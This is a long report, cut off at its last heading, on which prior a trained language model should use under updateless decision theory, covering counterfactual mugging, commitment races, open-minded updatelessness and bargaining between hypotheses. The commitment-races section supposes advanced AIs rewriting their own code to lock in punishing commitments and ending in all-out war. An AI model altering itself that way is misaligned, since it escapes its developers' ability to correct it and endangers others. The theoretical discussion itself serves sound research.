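A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. The commenter argued that the cases differ because the person who pays Omega exists whatever they do, while an agent facing an empty box could have made its own situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possibilities, which is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

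This leaves fewer cases in which we have to choose a trained model's prior. Committing to one box is the better policy under any odds that make the predictor reliable, so it doesn't matter whether those odds come from the base model or the deployed weights. The starting point does change the answer for all three coins, which are mixed-upside cases. Demski notes that some decision theories get the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, and thinks an agent may need a separate mechanism for each. A model with only the all-upside mechanism would refuse to pay for coin C, so it wouldn't need a prior for the toss.

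### What to update on

Martín Soto describes a range of positions in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). At one extreme, the agent commits now to a course of action that it will never revise. At the other, it updates on everything, as CDT and EDT agents usually do. Agents in between update on some kinds of information and not others.

Soto adds that these options don't fall in a single order. An agent that starts from the deployed weights updates on coins A and B but not on C. Another agent could update on B but not on A, even though the model learned A first and so was never in that state of belief. The stages of training are therefore only a few of the possible starting points.

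Whether and when an agent should start acting updatelessly depends on a trade-off between using new information and preventing others from exploiting its responses. Standard results in decision theory imply that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but those results can fail when others predict how the agent will respond to what it learns. Suppose an agent gives way whenever it learns that a rival has made a firm demand. This avoids fights with stubborn rivals, but any rival who knows this policy has a reason to make firm demands. If the agent ignores such demands, rivals can't exploit it in this way, but it will fight those who were never going to back down.

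Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of this line of research, objected that an updateless agent never has reason to fear information, because it reacts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes. The trade-off is about whether its actions should depend on what it learns, and it has to decide that using its prior. It can't learn everything first and then decide which parts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

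One commenter suggested updating on one's own computations but not on observations. A model that did this could think about Omega's game for as long as it liked and would still pay for coin C, because the user's report is an observation and the model wouldn't update on it. Soto doubted that computations and observations can be sharply separated, and expected that some agents would see an advantage in committing before they had finished a calculation. The model would also lose any gain when Omega bets on a digit of pi, since it would calculate the digit and refuse to pay if it had lost. The commenter accepted this because such bets seemed rare. Soto replied that bargaining may produce situations with the same structure.

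Demski sees no clean solution for mathematical bets. To evaluate such a bet, the agent must know enough mathematics to understand the game but not enough to know the answer. If the bet is on whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many quick primality tests the prior should include. The agent also needs beliefs about how Omega chose the bet. If Omega looks for complicated false statements and asks for money whenever a statement is false, agreeing to pay is a bad policy even for someone who can't tell which statements are false.

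A commenter on Demski's post proposed that the agent think for a short fixed time, choose whichever successor program then looks best, and run it. Demski answered that beliefs formed so quickly might be bad enough to make the agent choose a terrible policy. A language model faces the same problem if it commits in its first sentence, when it has hardly considered the question, but after several pages of reasoning it may already have worked out the answer.

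### The pressure to commit early

An agent can benefit from committing early when it interacts with other agents. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents that choose only by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whom they expect to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible. The agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does. An agent is first in this sense if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo argues that agents have a strong incentive to go updateless as early as they can, because doing so amounts to making many commitments at once.

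Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and each can either commit to demanding $80 or wait. If only one commits, the other accepts $20. If neither commits, they get $50 each, and if both do, they get nothing. For an agent that thinks the other will commit with probability c, the two options are worth

$$\text{commit: }80(1-c)\qquad\text{wait: }50(1-c)+20c$$

Committing is better whenever c is below 60%. If both agents put c at 30%, each expects $56 from committing and $41 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing. Either could have had $20 by waiting to see what the other had done. But if a rival knows that an agent always waits, the rival can commit and leave that agent with only $20.

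In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think briefly about game theory, and then each alters itself to punish anyone who bullies it. They have adopted slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's idea of a reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments lead them into all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more exposed to this than people are, because an AI can make a lasting commitment by changing its code, but he is tentative about how serious the problem is.

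It also describes how Kokotajlo, on first learning about updatelessness, resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that this hadn't been a real commitment.

The ability to commit can also help agents cooperate. In *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an AI that commits to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same commitment. But the Center warns that AIs with this ability might lock in incompatible demands.

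For a trained model, the race favours early starting points because a policy chosen from the base model's beliefs takes so little into account that it is hard to exploit. This is a bad reason to start early, since the same ignorance can make the policy badly wrong. The base model may have learned a good deal of game theory, but it has no information about the particular systems that the finished model will later bargain with. Macé and colleagues worry that early AIs will go updateless before they have conceived of some important possibilities, and propose letting such agents revise their priors afterwards.

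Soto also asks which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that acts on its prior whatever it learns is like a gambler who maximises expected wealth and will probably go broke, while an updateful agent is like a more cautious gambler who survives. But updateful agents might lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. Soto doesn't know which effect would be stronger, either in training or in later dealings between AIs.

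### Selves with different correlations

The argument so far relies on the assumption that an agent that can bind its later self would want that self to be updateless. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent would often want something else, because its earlier and later selves may be correlated with different agents.

In Finnveden's main example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose a program that never pays or an updateless EDT program that reasons from Alice's prior. By that prior, there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless program too, and the two programs would almost certainly act alike. Alice's updateless program would therefore pay, since it expects

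−$1 + ½ × $10 = +$4

from paying and about nothing from refusing.

But Alice believes that the choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or Bob's program will do. Whatever Bob's program sends, Alice ends up a dollar better off with the program that never pays, so Alice chooses it. Both calculations use the same prior, but they differ because the program's act is correlated with Bob's program, while Alice's act isn't correlated with Bob or Bob's program.

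Finnveden expects that an EDT agent would generally design its successor to benefit the agents with whom it was itself correlated when it made the choice, and to look for evidence about who they were. Such a successor differs from the most natural form of updateless EDT, which would consider what its own acts are evidence for.

Finnveden assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choices. Omega's game depends on prediction, so the argument doesn't change the verdicts on coin C. It matters more for cooperation among copies of a model. At the start of a conversation, a model is in nearly the same position as every other copy with the same instructions. An hour later, it may resemble only the few copies that have had a similar conversation. If it had committed itself at the start, it would keep serving the larger group.

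Demski replied that results about which successors an agent would choose always rest on assumptions, and that one more assumption would exclude this counterexample. It is that an act has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce it. Demski called this a big assumption but said we should expect to need one like it, because defending updatelessness already requires assuming that the world responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it.

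Finnveden accepted that this assumption would probably defeat the counterexample but doubted that it holds in practice. A person's decision about how to program an AI is presumably correlated mainly with those of other people and other evolved creatures. If that AI becomes superintelligent and faces the same choice a thousand years later, its decision is presumably correlated mainly with those of other superintelligences. Finnveden seems right about a case this extreme. The assumption is more plausible for a model that commits a few sentences before it acts, which is another reason to prefer a late starting point.

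### Doing without a prior

Each of these difficulties comes from judging policies by something other than the agent's present beliefs. On the updateful view, present beliefs are enough, so nobody has to find a trained model's prior. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for this view with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most.

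In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tests the principle on a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill you if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict you again.

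Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, recommends taking the left box and burning to death. This is the better policy by the odds that held before the prediction. Someone who always takes the left box saves $100 and runs a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, which is worthwhile unless dying is as bad as losing $10²⁶. MacAskill takes this to show that those odds matter little to someone who can see the bomb. Paying for coin C violates the same principle, though the loss is much smaller.

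Demski answered that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, that process includes the prediction, so the odds used to judge a policy are part of the problem. This works for a story whose author says where the process begins. For a trained model, the process could begin with the prompt, with fine-tuning or with the toss of coin A, and Demski didn't say which.

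MacAskill also argued that judging by the prior gives absurd advice in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, and then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado is still the better choice by your prior. Demski replied that the updateless rule compares policies, and that the best policy by the same prior is to taste both and choose the one you prefer. This reply works because nobody is rewarding you for what you would have chosen if you had preferred avocado.

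An updateful theorist who grants that payers do better on average can use MacAskill's distinction between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for making decisions. One can hold that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act but that it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell who is that sort of person. The best procedure depends on the world. For example, if people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, it would be better to follow almost any other theory.

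According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann also thinks that updateful and updateless theories answer different questions, one about acts and the other about policies. Soto reports that Herrmann would drop talk of counterfactuals and have agents update on everything. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* offers a supporting principle, that a theory should leave out events the agent considers impossible. A model that is certain coin C landed tails would then leave the heads outcome out of its decision.

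Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* adds a third question, which agent to build. Wyeth thinks much of the dispute between CDT and EDT is confused because it mixes the three questions. Someone designing an agent for a universe full of Omegas should make it take one box in Newcomb's problem. Wyeth would also take one box, but only because of the chance of being in a simulation.

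Questions about agents and policies are for a deployed model's developers to answer, and they can do so before release using their own beliefs. The model then only has to choose an act. The updateful view is strongest here, because it gives both the developers and the model a sensible task, and neither has to reconstruct what the base model believed.

The usual reply is that an updateful agent would stop being updateful if it could. Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote *Open-minded updatelessness*, pointed out under Soto's post that such an agent need not be inconsistent. If it foresees that it will refuse Omega, it never plans to pay, so it never breaks a plan. Wei Dai proposed testing instead whether the agent would keep its decision theory if it could choose another. Before the toss, it would not, because it would rather become an agent that pays. Kollin agreed that the agent might fail this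 test but asked why that should count against a theory of rational choice.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* goes further, arguing that an agent should make its later self updateless in general, because the agent often can't specify the best policy in advance and its later self will be better at working it out. On this view, most agents that exist later would descend from ones that did this. But if Finnveden is right, an EDT agent would turn itself into something other than a standard updateless agent.

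It is also unclear how much an agent can bind itself by deciding to. In the discussion of *Functional decision theory: not even wrong, also wrong* (2026), a defender of CDT complains that critics let an agent adopt functional decision theory by an act of will, but don't let a CDT agent resolve to keep a promise. If resolve is enough to bind an agent, it should work for both. A language model can write "I will pay" early in a conversation, but it may later decide not to. A contract with a penalty, like the one Nesov describes, would be more reliable, but the model would need money and the means to sign it.

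None of this helps a model that reads about the toss in the user's first message. It had no earlier chance to commit, and given its present beliefs, it should keep the $100. But its developers had that chance before release, when, given their beliefs, a model that pays was the better one to build.

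## Keeping the prior open to revision

The proposals that give a trained model a prior all take it from some stage of training or use. On another view, no stage should settle the prior. The agent should still compare policies by a prior, but it should keep correcting that prior and work towards the one it would endorse on reflection. Macé and colleagues call this *open-minded updatelessness*, and Abram Demski has developed it since. They write about agents in general, and the application to coins A, B and C is this report's, not theirs.

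### Paying every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, begins with a repeated version of Nesov's game. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. A week later it asks again, explaining that it is still using the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

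The calculation is the same every week, so the updateless agent always pays. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 and received nothing, though under its prior those payments had an expected value of 100 × $4,950 = $495,000. Demski assumes that the agent values each dollar as much as the last and discounts the future somewhat to keep the total finite.

Demski suspected that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the bet were on a digit of π. But Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with paying, and another reader thought the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already half agree.

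### Lizard World

A second example raises a more serious problem. People who discuss the mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the odds in the story, but a real agent would have to learn that it was in such a story. It would need good evidence that Omega is honest and the coin is fair, and its prior would have to contain nothing else that bears on whether to pay. Demski finds this last condition implausible.

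Suppose the agent's prior gave a 50% chance to its ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is updateful everywhere else, including on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, sees no lizards and meets Omega. If q is the prior probability of Lizard World and L is the reward in dollars, refusing Omega is the better policy whenever

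$$qL>4{,}950\,(1-q)$$

With q at one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. With q at one in a million, the reward has to be about $4.95 billion, but a prior that includes Lizard World can also include lizards who offer that much. Seeing that it is on Earth doesn't help an updateless agent, because it doesn't lower q in response.

Narrowing the prior would remove the lizards, but agents need broad priors to learn what sort of world they are in. Demski's example of a broad prior is Solomonoff's, which, like AIXI's, covers every computable world. One reader objected that worlds that punish updating might cancel out those that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Demski still expected many of the agent's choices to depend more on imaginary worlds than on the one it was in.

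For a trained model, this counts against acting updatelessly from an early point in training. Pretraining text is full of gods and invented worlds with strange rules, and a base model gives some probability to continuing a story about any of them. If we treated those probabilities as the chances that the stories are true, a finished model might act for the sake of a world that it now knows to be fictional.

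### Two conditions for learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet to learn and still be somewhat updateless. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on the first n observations.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent's decisions must therefore eventually be optimal under its original prior, P₀, and under each updated prior. This is possible only if the same decisions come to be optimal under all these priors.

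In the endless mugging, if the coin's result is the first observation, paying every week is best under P₀ and refusing every week is best under P₁, so no agent can satisfy the condition. Learning-UDT therefore restricts the prior more than the decision procedure. Under an acceptable prior, what an agent does in one possible world cannot go on affecting what it gets in another forever.

*Eventual Learning* changes the procedure instead. At each time t, the agent follows the updateless rule with the prior

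$$P_{f(t)},\qquad f(t)\ \text{increasing without bound}$$

An agent with f(t) = t is fully updateful. Demski has in mind a function that grows more slowly, so the agent stays updateless about recent observations and updates on old ones.

Suppose an agent makes one observation a week, learns in week 10 how the coin landed, and sets f(t) to a tenth of t, rounded down. It pays Omega from week 10 to week 99, a total of $9,000, and stops in week 100, when f(t) reaches 10. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying indefinitely, because each result would still be recent when Omega asked for the money.

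Eventual Learning, applied to a trained model, means that no stage remains the starting point permanently. If the starting point moved forward through the model's history, the model would stop paying for coin A first, then for B and finally for C. The condition allows any f that grows without bound, so someone who adopts it has to choose how quickly the starting point moves past each stage, instead of choosing one stage to keep.

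Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless agents can fail to learn which problem they face, even though the usual argument for such agents assumes they know this. He doesn't insist on it as a requirement of rationality. One drawback of Eventual Learning is that, before the toss, an agent that will eventually update on the coin would rather bind itself never to do so. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unmodified either, and that one with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance.

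A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* agreed that no agent can both be perfectly updateless and learn. The reviewer proposed being updateless about physical facts but not about logic, so that an agent would pay in a counterfactual mugging decided by a coin toss but refuse in one decided by a digit of π. The reviewer expected this to imply something like Eventual Learning but had not yet proved it.

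### Whether a better prior would be enough

Dai asked whether the lizards were a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might start out nearly certain that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai suggested that the prior is at fault in both cases, and that a reasonable prior would give such beings very little weight. Dai also thought that working out what priors should be was part of philosophy.

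Demski replied that updateful agents have more ways to recover from a bad prior. Evidence can lower the probability of the apple god, and a designer can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. Neither method reduces the weight that an updateless agent gives to Lizard World, since only the prior probability counts. Giving complicated worlds less weight may not help much either, because the lizards could reward updateful conduct in all worlds, and a description of them then wouldn't need to single out Earth. (If the total reward is bounded, spreading it over many worlds does leave less for good behaviour on Earth.)

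Dai is right that a good enough prior would solve the problem. But nobody chose a language model's probabilities to be a good prior for policies, so Dai's reply still needs a way to turn them into one. Demski proposes that the agent keep improving its prior after it starts to act.

Martín Soto doubted that this escapes the trade-off between using new information and being exploited through it, and argued that no general rule can distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones in advance. Even "which beliefs I endorse" is a fact about the world, and another agent could punish those who revise their prior after learning it.

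Demski was willing to assume that nobody does so, provided the resulting theory also gave sensible results if somebody did. In the endless mugging, an agent could pay some number of times and then stop, getting part of the benefit without giving up too much in the world where the coin landed tails. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose between the two each time.

Soto suggested studying which kinds of information are safe for an agent to learn in the actual world, including safe ways to extract information from people. Soto observed that this approach makes the pretraining of language models part of safety work. The developers' choice of text would partly determine which facts a model had already updated on by the time it could choose a policy.

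Cole Wyeth (2025) objects to the whole project of choosing a point from which to act updatelessly. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he reports that he spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found no agreement on how far back an agent should go. On the strongest view, it should go back to before it existed, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason, so any error in its prior would do enormous damage. If it were also updateless about mathematics, it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it had once been wrong about a theorem.

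As an alternative, Wyeth suggests that an EDT agent use everything it currently knows to choose a policy, and choose again whenever it has reason to. But this agent would have much the same problem if it could rewrite itself as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing. Wyeth therefore advises against handing "a newborn agent a screwdriver". A language model's developers can follow this advice quite easily, because they decide when a model gets the means to change itself.

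### Which prior to build into a superintelligence

Demski makes the positive argument for revising priors in a dialogue with an imagined critic. In the dialogue's hypothetical scenario, we have discovered exactly what people value and know how to build an updateless superintelligent AI, and only its prior remains to be chosen.

The critic rejects a broad prior such as Solomonoff's, because the AI would sacrifice things people want for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. A prior with too much knowledge is also bad, because the AI would refuse trades that people would have endorsed before they had that knowledge. The critic concludes that the designers should give the AI exactly their own prior.

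The designers cannot write down their own prior, so the critic proposes that the AI estimate it by studying people. Demski asks whether the AI should be updateless about that estimate. Suppose the designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and cannot tell which is right, although the AI will be able to. Suppose also that P₁ is right, and that an AI giving the two equal weight would cause a catastrophe by the standards of P₁. The critic agrees that the AI should then update on which candidate is correct.

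Demski replies that people are in the same position as this AI. They are still finding out which prior they want to use, so they shouldn't be updateless about that either. On reflection, Demski prefers to describe this as uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse rather than about "our own beliefs", because the second phrase suggests that the answer is already in our heads.

The critic also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since by its own lights no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers, because Bob knows more, without knowing what his probabilities are. If she defers to him completely, then

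$$P_A\big(X\mid P_B(X)=y\big)=y$$

for every proposition X. The critic points out that when Alice learns what Bob thinks, she can just condition on it in the ordinary way, with no separate step of changing her prior. But to do that, Alice's prior must already include every set of beliefs that Bob might have, and it may have no room for them if Bob's beliefs are as detailed as her own. The same difficulty arises if "Bob" is Alice's older and wiser self. A base model is in Alice's position with respect to the finished model, since it can hardly contain in full detail the beliefs of every model that fine-tuning might produce from it.

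This leaves open what makes one prior more worth endorsing than another. Accuracy can't be the whole standard, because the most accurate belief about a coin that has landed tails is that it landed tails. Demski's partial answer, for coins, is that a toss counts as fair if it belongs naturally to a long series of tosses in which heads comes up about half the time, with no other pattern that a reasoner of limited intelligence could exploit.

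By this standard, coins A, B and C are alike, because each belongs to the same sort of series. A model would therefore endorse even odds for all three and pay three times, whichever stage of training it learned the results in. An agent that starts before pretraining would follow the same policy, but the even odds no longer have to come from a randomly initialised network. The standard is less helpful with MBlume's marble, because it isn't clear what series of marbles that one belongs to.

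### Possibilities the agent has not conceived

Macé and colleagues came to open-mindedness from a different problem. They worry that AIs will commit themselves before thinking of some important possibilities.

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* describes someone who receives a wrapped book and, having never heard of short stories, assumes that it is either a novel or a volume of poems. If they are certain that it is one or the other, conditioning will never give short stories a positive probability.

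One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call the *catch-all*. Many of them consider it defective because nothing tells the agent how much to reserve. De Canson thinks this objection fails, and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory can treat growing awareness as learning to draw finer distinctions. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) instead gives the agent a separate number for how much she values learning something unforeseeable, because she doesn't know which models of the world she is missing and so can't move probability onto them.

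An agent that reserves some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of may become more cautious about making commitments. But a defender of open-minded updatelessness pointed out that this doesn't determine which prior the agent should use to judge its commitments once it thinks of a specific new possibility.

Macé and colleagues propose that whenever the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should replace its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. It still doesn't condition on what it has observed since time 0.

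How to set the revised prior remains open. A popular rule is to preserve the ratios between the old probabilities, so if heads and tails were equally likely before, they stay equally likely. The rule fails when the new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. If an agent had never thought of trick coins and then realises that Omega might use one that always lands tails, it should no longer treat heads and tails as equally likely.

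For a trained model, this separates the facts it knows from the possibilities it can conceive of, although the two change together during training. A base model might never have considered No-mega, the being that rewards people who refuse Omega. The finished model could include No-mega in its prior and still treat coin B's result as unknown, even though it was never in that state of belief during training.

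### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees that move before choosing her own. If they both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If the opponent dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If the opponent swerves and she dares, she gets 0.

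A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice would dare in any case, and dares if it predicts that she would swerve. A "crazy" opponent always dares. It might have committed to this because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered, so it needn't be irrational.

Let p be Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy. If her policy is always to dare, a normal opponent will swerve and a crazy one will crash into her, so her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, both types will dare and she will get −1. Swerving is therefore the better policy when p is above 1/10.

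Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans always to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. When it dares instead, she realizes for the first time that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice ignores this possibility and keeps to her plan, while an open-minded Alice asks what p she should have had at the beginning. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves.

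An updateful Alice would swerve after seeing the opponent dare, whatever the value of p, because −1 is better than −10. The open-minded Alice's choice depends on what she decides p should have been. If she decided on 1/20, always daring would have been worth −0.5, so she would dare and crash.

But a normal opponent can predict that daring will make Alice think of crazy opponents and then swerve, so it dares.

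| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever happens | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve on thinking of the crazy type | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Against a normal opponent, Alice's open-mindedness lowers her payoff by 1, because the opponent deliberately put an idea into her head. But giving way is still the better policy by the prior she now endorses. So in this game, an opponent can exploit the policy that is best beforehand.

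Macé and colleagues also define a more cautious version, in which the agent revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. Here, that agent dares whatever happens. They reject this version because it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and the results in the table support their view for this value of p.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races, asked in a comment on the post how far revising the prior helps. Agents could adopt crazy strategies so that others would learn of them, include them in their revised priors and give way. A defender replied that this only gives others a reason to tell you things you would have wanted to know from the start. If Alice had always known about crazy opponents, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal opponent would have dared anyway.

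The reply works when Alice learns of every relevant possibility, but an opponent might tell her about crazy opponents without telling her that normal ones often imitate them. A deployed model is particularly exposed to this because any user can describe a new possibility in the prompt with almost no effort. Kokotajlo thought it plausible, however, that an agent's reconstructed prior is harder to manipulate than its present beliefs.

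An open-minded agent may also come to prefer being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues expect this only if open-mindedness takes more computation, if the agent fears acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. For instance, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

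### Puppies and rainbows

A reader offered Demski an apparent answer to the argument about P₁ and P₂. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with time for the computation will do it and open the right envelope. Without time, it will open neither, since choosing at random is worth −$4,950. The agent's policy assigns an action to each result of the computation, so the agent can learn from the result without changing its prior. It might learn which prior is correct in the same way.

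Demski (2025) grants in *Geometric UDT* that this often works. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and a superintelligence can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Any other outcome is worth nothing.

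Always making rainbows is worth 50 on average, and always making puppies is worth 45. Finding out what people value and making that is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, so an updateless agent chooses to learn.

The answer changes if values extend beyond the actual world. Someone who values puppies may want puppies to exist even in a world whose people value rainbows, much as opponents of torture want none of it anywhere. Demski calls a hypothesis about values *nosy* if it implies that what happens in other possible worlds matters. This does not require other worlds to exist. A person might care about what happens in a detailed simulation of one world run in the other. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, and some people care about patterns in abstract mathematical systems.

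Suppose both hypotheses are nosy, meaning that under each one, what happens in the other world matters as much as what happens in its own. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is now worth 200.

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | **100** |
| Make what people value | **95** | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

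The updateless agent now makes rainbows whatever it finds out. If people value puppies, it will know this three seconds after it starts and ignore it. What happens in Lizard World likewise depends on the agent's conduct elsewhere. Demski is unwilling to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may be nosy.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The fallback, which applies if they reach no agreement, is whatever policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent then uses a rule from bargaining theory, due to John Nash, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over this fallback:

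$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_{i}\big(EU_i(\pi)-EU_i(\pi_{\text{fallback}})\big)$$

Here EU_i is a policy's expected utility if hypothesis i is true. As a reader's comment made clear, the rule must exclude policies that fall below the fallback for any hypothesis, because otherwise two losses would multiply to a positive number. Demski also considers giving more weight to more probable hypotheses, which would make the result depend less on how one divides the prior into hypotheses.

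In the nosy example, the fallback is to make whichever thing people value, which is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Every extra puppy means fewer rainbows, so no policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, and the agent keeps to it. The agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely, so by its own estimate it gives up 5 points on average to avoid ignoring what people value.

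Bargaining can do better than the fallback when each world is well suited to making what the other values. In a made-up case, the world where people value puppies can make rainbows worth 300 or puppies worth 60, and the world where people value rainbows can make rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 100. Both hypotheses are nosy, as before.

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Average |
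|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 500 | **250** |
| Make what people value (fallback) | 60 | 200 | 130 |
| Make what people in the other world value | **100** | **300** | 200 |

An ordinary updateless agent would choose the first policy because it has the highest average, while an updateful agent would choose the second. Bargaining selects the third, which gains 40 on one hypothesis and 100 on the other. No mixture of policies gives a larger product of those two gains.

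An ordinary updateless agent would also choose the third policy if its prior gave puppies a probability between 2/3 and 5/6. In general, a policy that cannot be improved for one hypothesis without a loss for another is best under some prior. Demski therefore distinguishes the agent's *honest* prior, here even odds, from the *fair* prior, under which the bargained policy is best. On this proposal, the prior an agent should use to choose policies need not match its beliefs at any point in its history.

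The reader who had described the envelopes objected that if both hypotheses are nosy, it doesn't matter which world we are in, and the agent should make rainbows because they are cheaper. Demski agreed, if "half puppies, half rainbows" describes what people want. But Demski argued that if people have definite values and just don't know what they are, the bargained policy is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be.

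That is true only in comparison with the updateful policy, since the bargained policy never does worse than that one. In the original nosy example, if people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the bargained policy is worth 100. The case for bargaining is that it rules out the worst result, in which the AI knows what people value and produces none of it, but someone who cares only about the average has no reason to accept it.

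The rule also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose people want as many puppies as possible under one hypothesis and as few as possible under another. Any change in the number of puppies is worse under one of them, so the number has to stay as it is, and both have a gain of zero. A third hypothesis might gain 40 from extra rainbows, but 0 × 0 × 40 is still zero, so the rule scores this improvement the same as the fallback. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common when machine learning generates them, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests that the agent might then bargain only within some coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

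### Paying some of the time

Demski had tried applying bargaining to the repeated mugging a year earlier, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times, always over the same coin flip. The agent bargains between the world where the coin landed heads and the world where it landed tails by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two.

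| Times it pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | **6,150,000** |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, without updating on the coin. This fits the intuition that one should pay Omega at first but not forever.

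However, the result depends on the fallback, which is what each world gets if they fail to agree. Multiplying final wealth assumes a fallback of zero, so even a world that ends with $300 counts as having gained. With the updateful fallback from *Geometric UDT*, the agent refuses Omega and has $500 in either world. Any payment would leave it worse off if the coin landed tails, so it never pays. Demski had already noticed that the heads world has nothing to offer the tails world in return, and could only suppose that some larger bargain would include being mugged occasionally.

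The agent is in effect updateless about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so its choice also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the updateful fallback protects each of them and the agent refuses to pay. But if a single hypothesis states that the coin is fair, it covers both results, and the agent averages over them before any bargaining begins. Paying once raises expected utility under that hypothesis by $4,950, so the agent pays, provided that paying doesn't lower expected utility under any other hypothesis.

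A model that bargained in this way would pay for coin C if its hypotheses specified only that the coins were fair, and would refuse if they also specified how coin C landed. The same goes for coins A and B, so whoever divides the prior into hypotheses has to decide how much of what the model learned in training to include in them.

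## Whether models that know how they were trained may keep different priors

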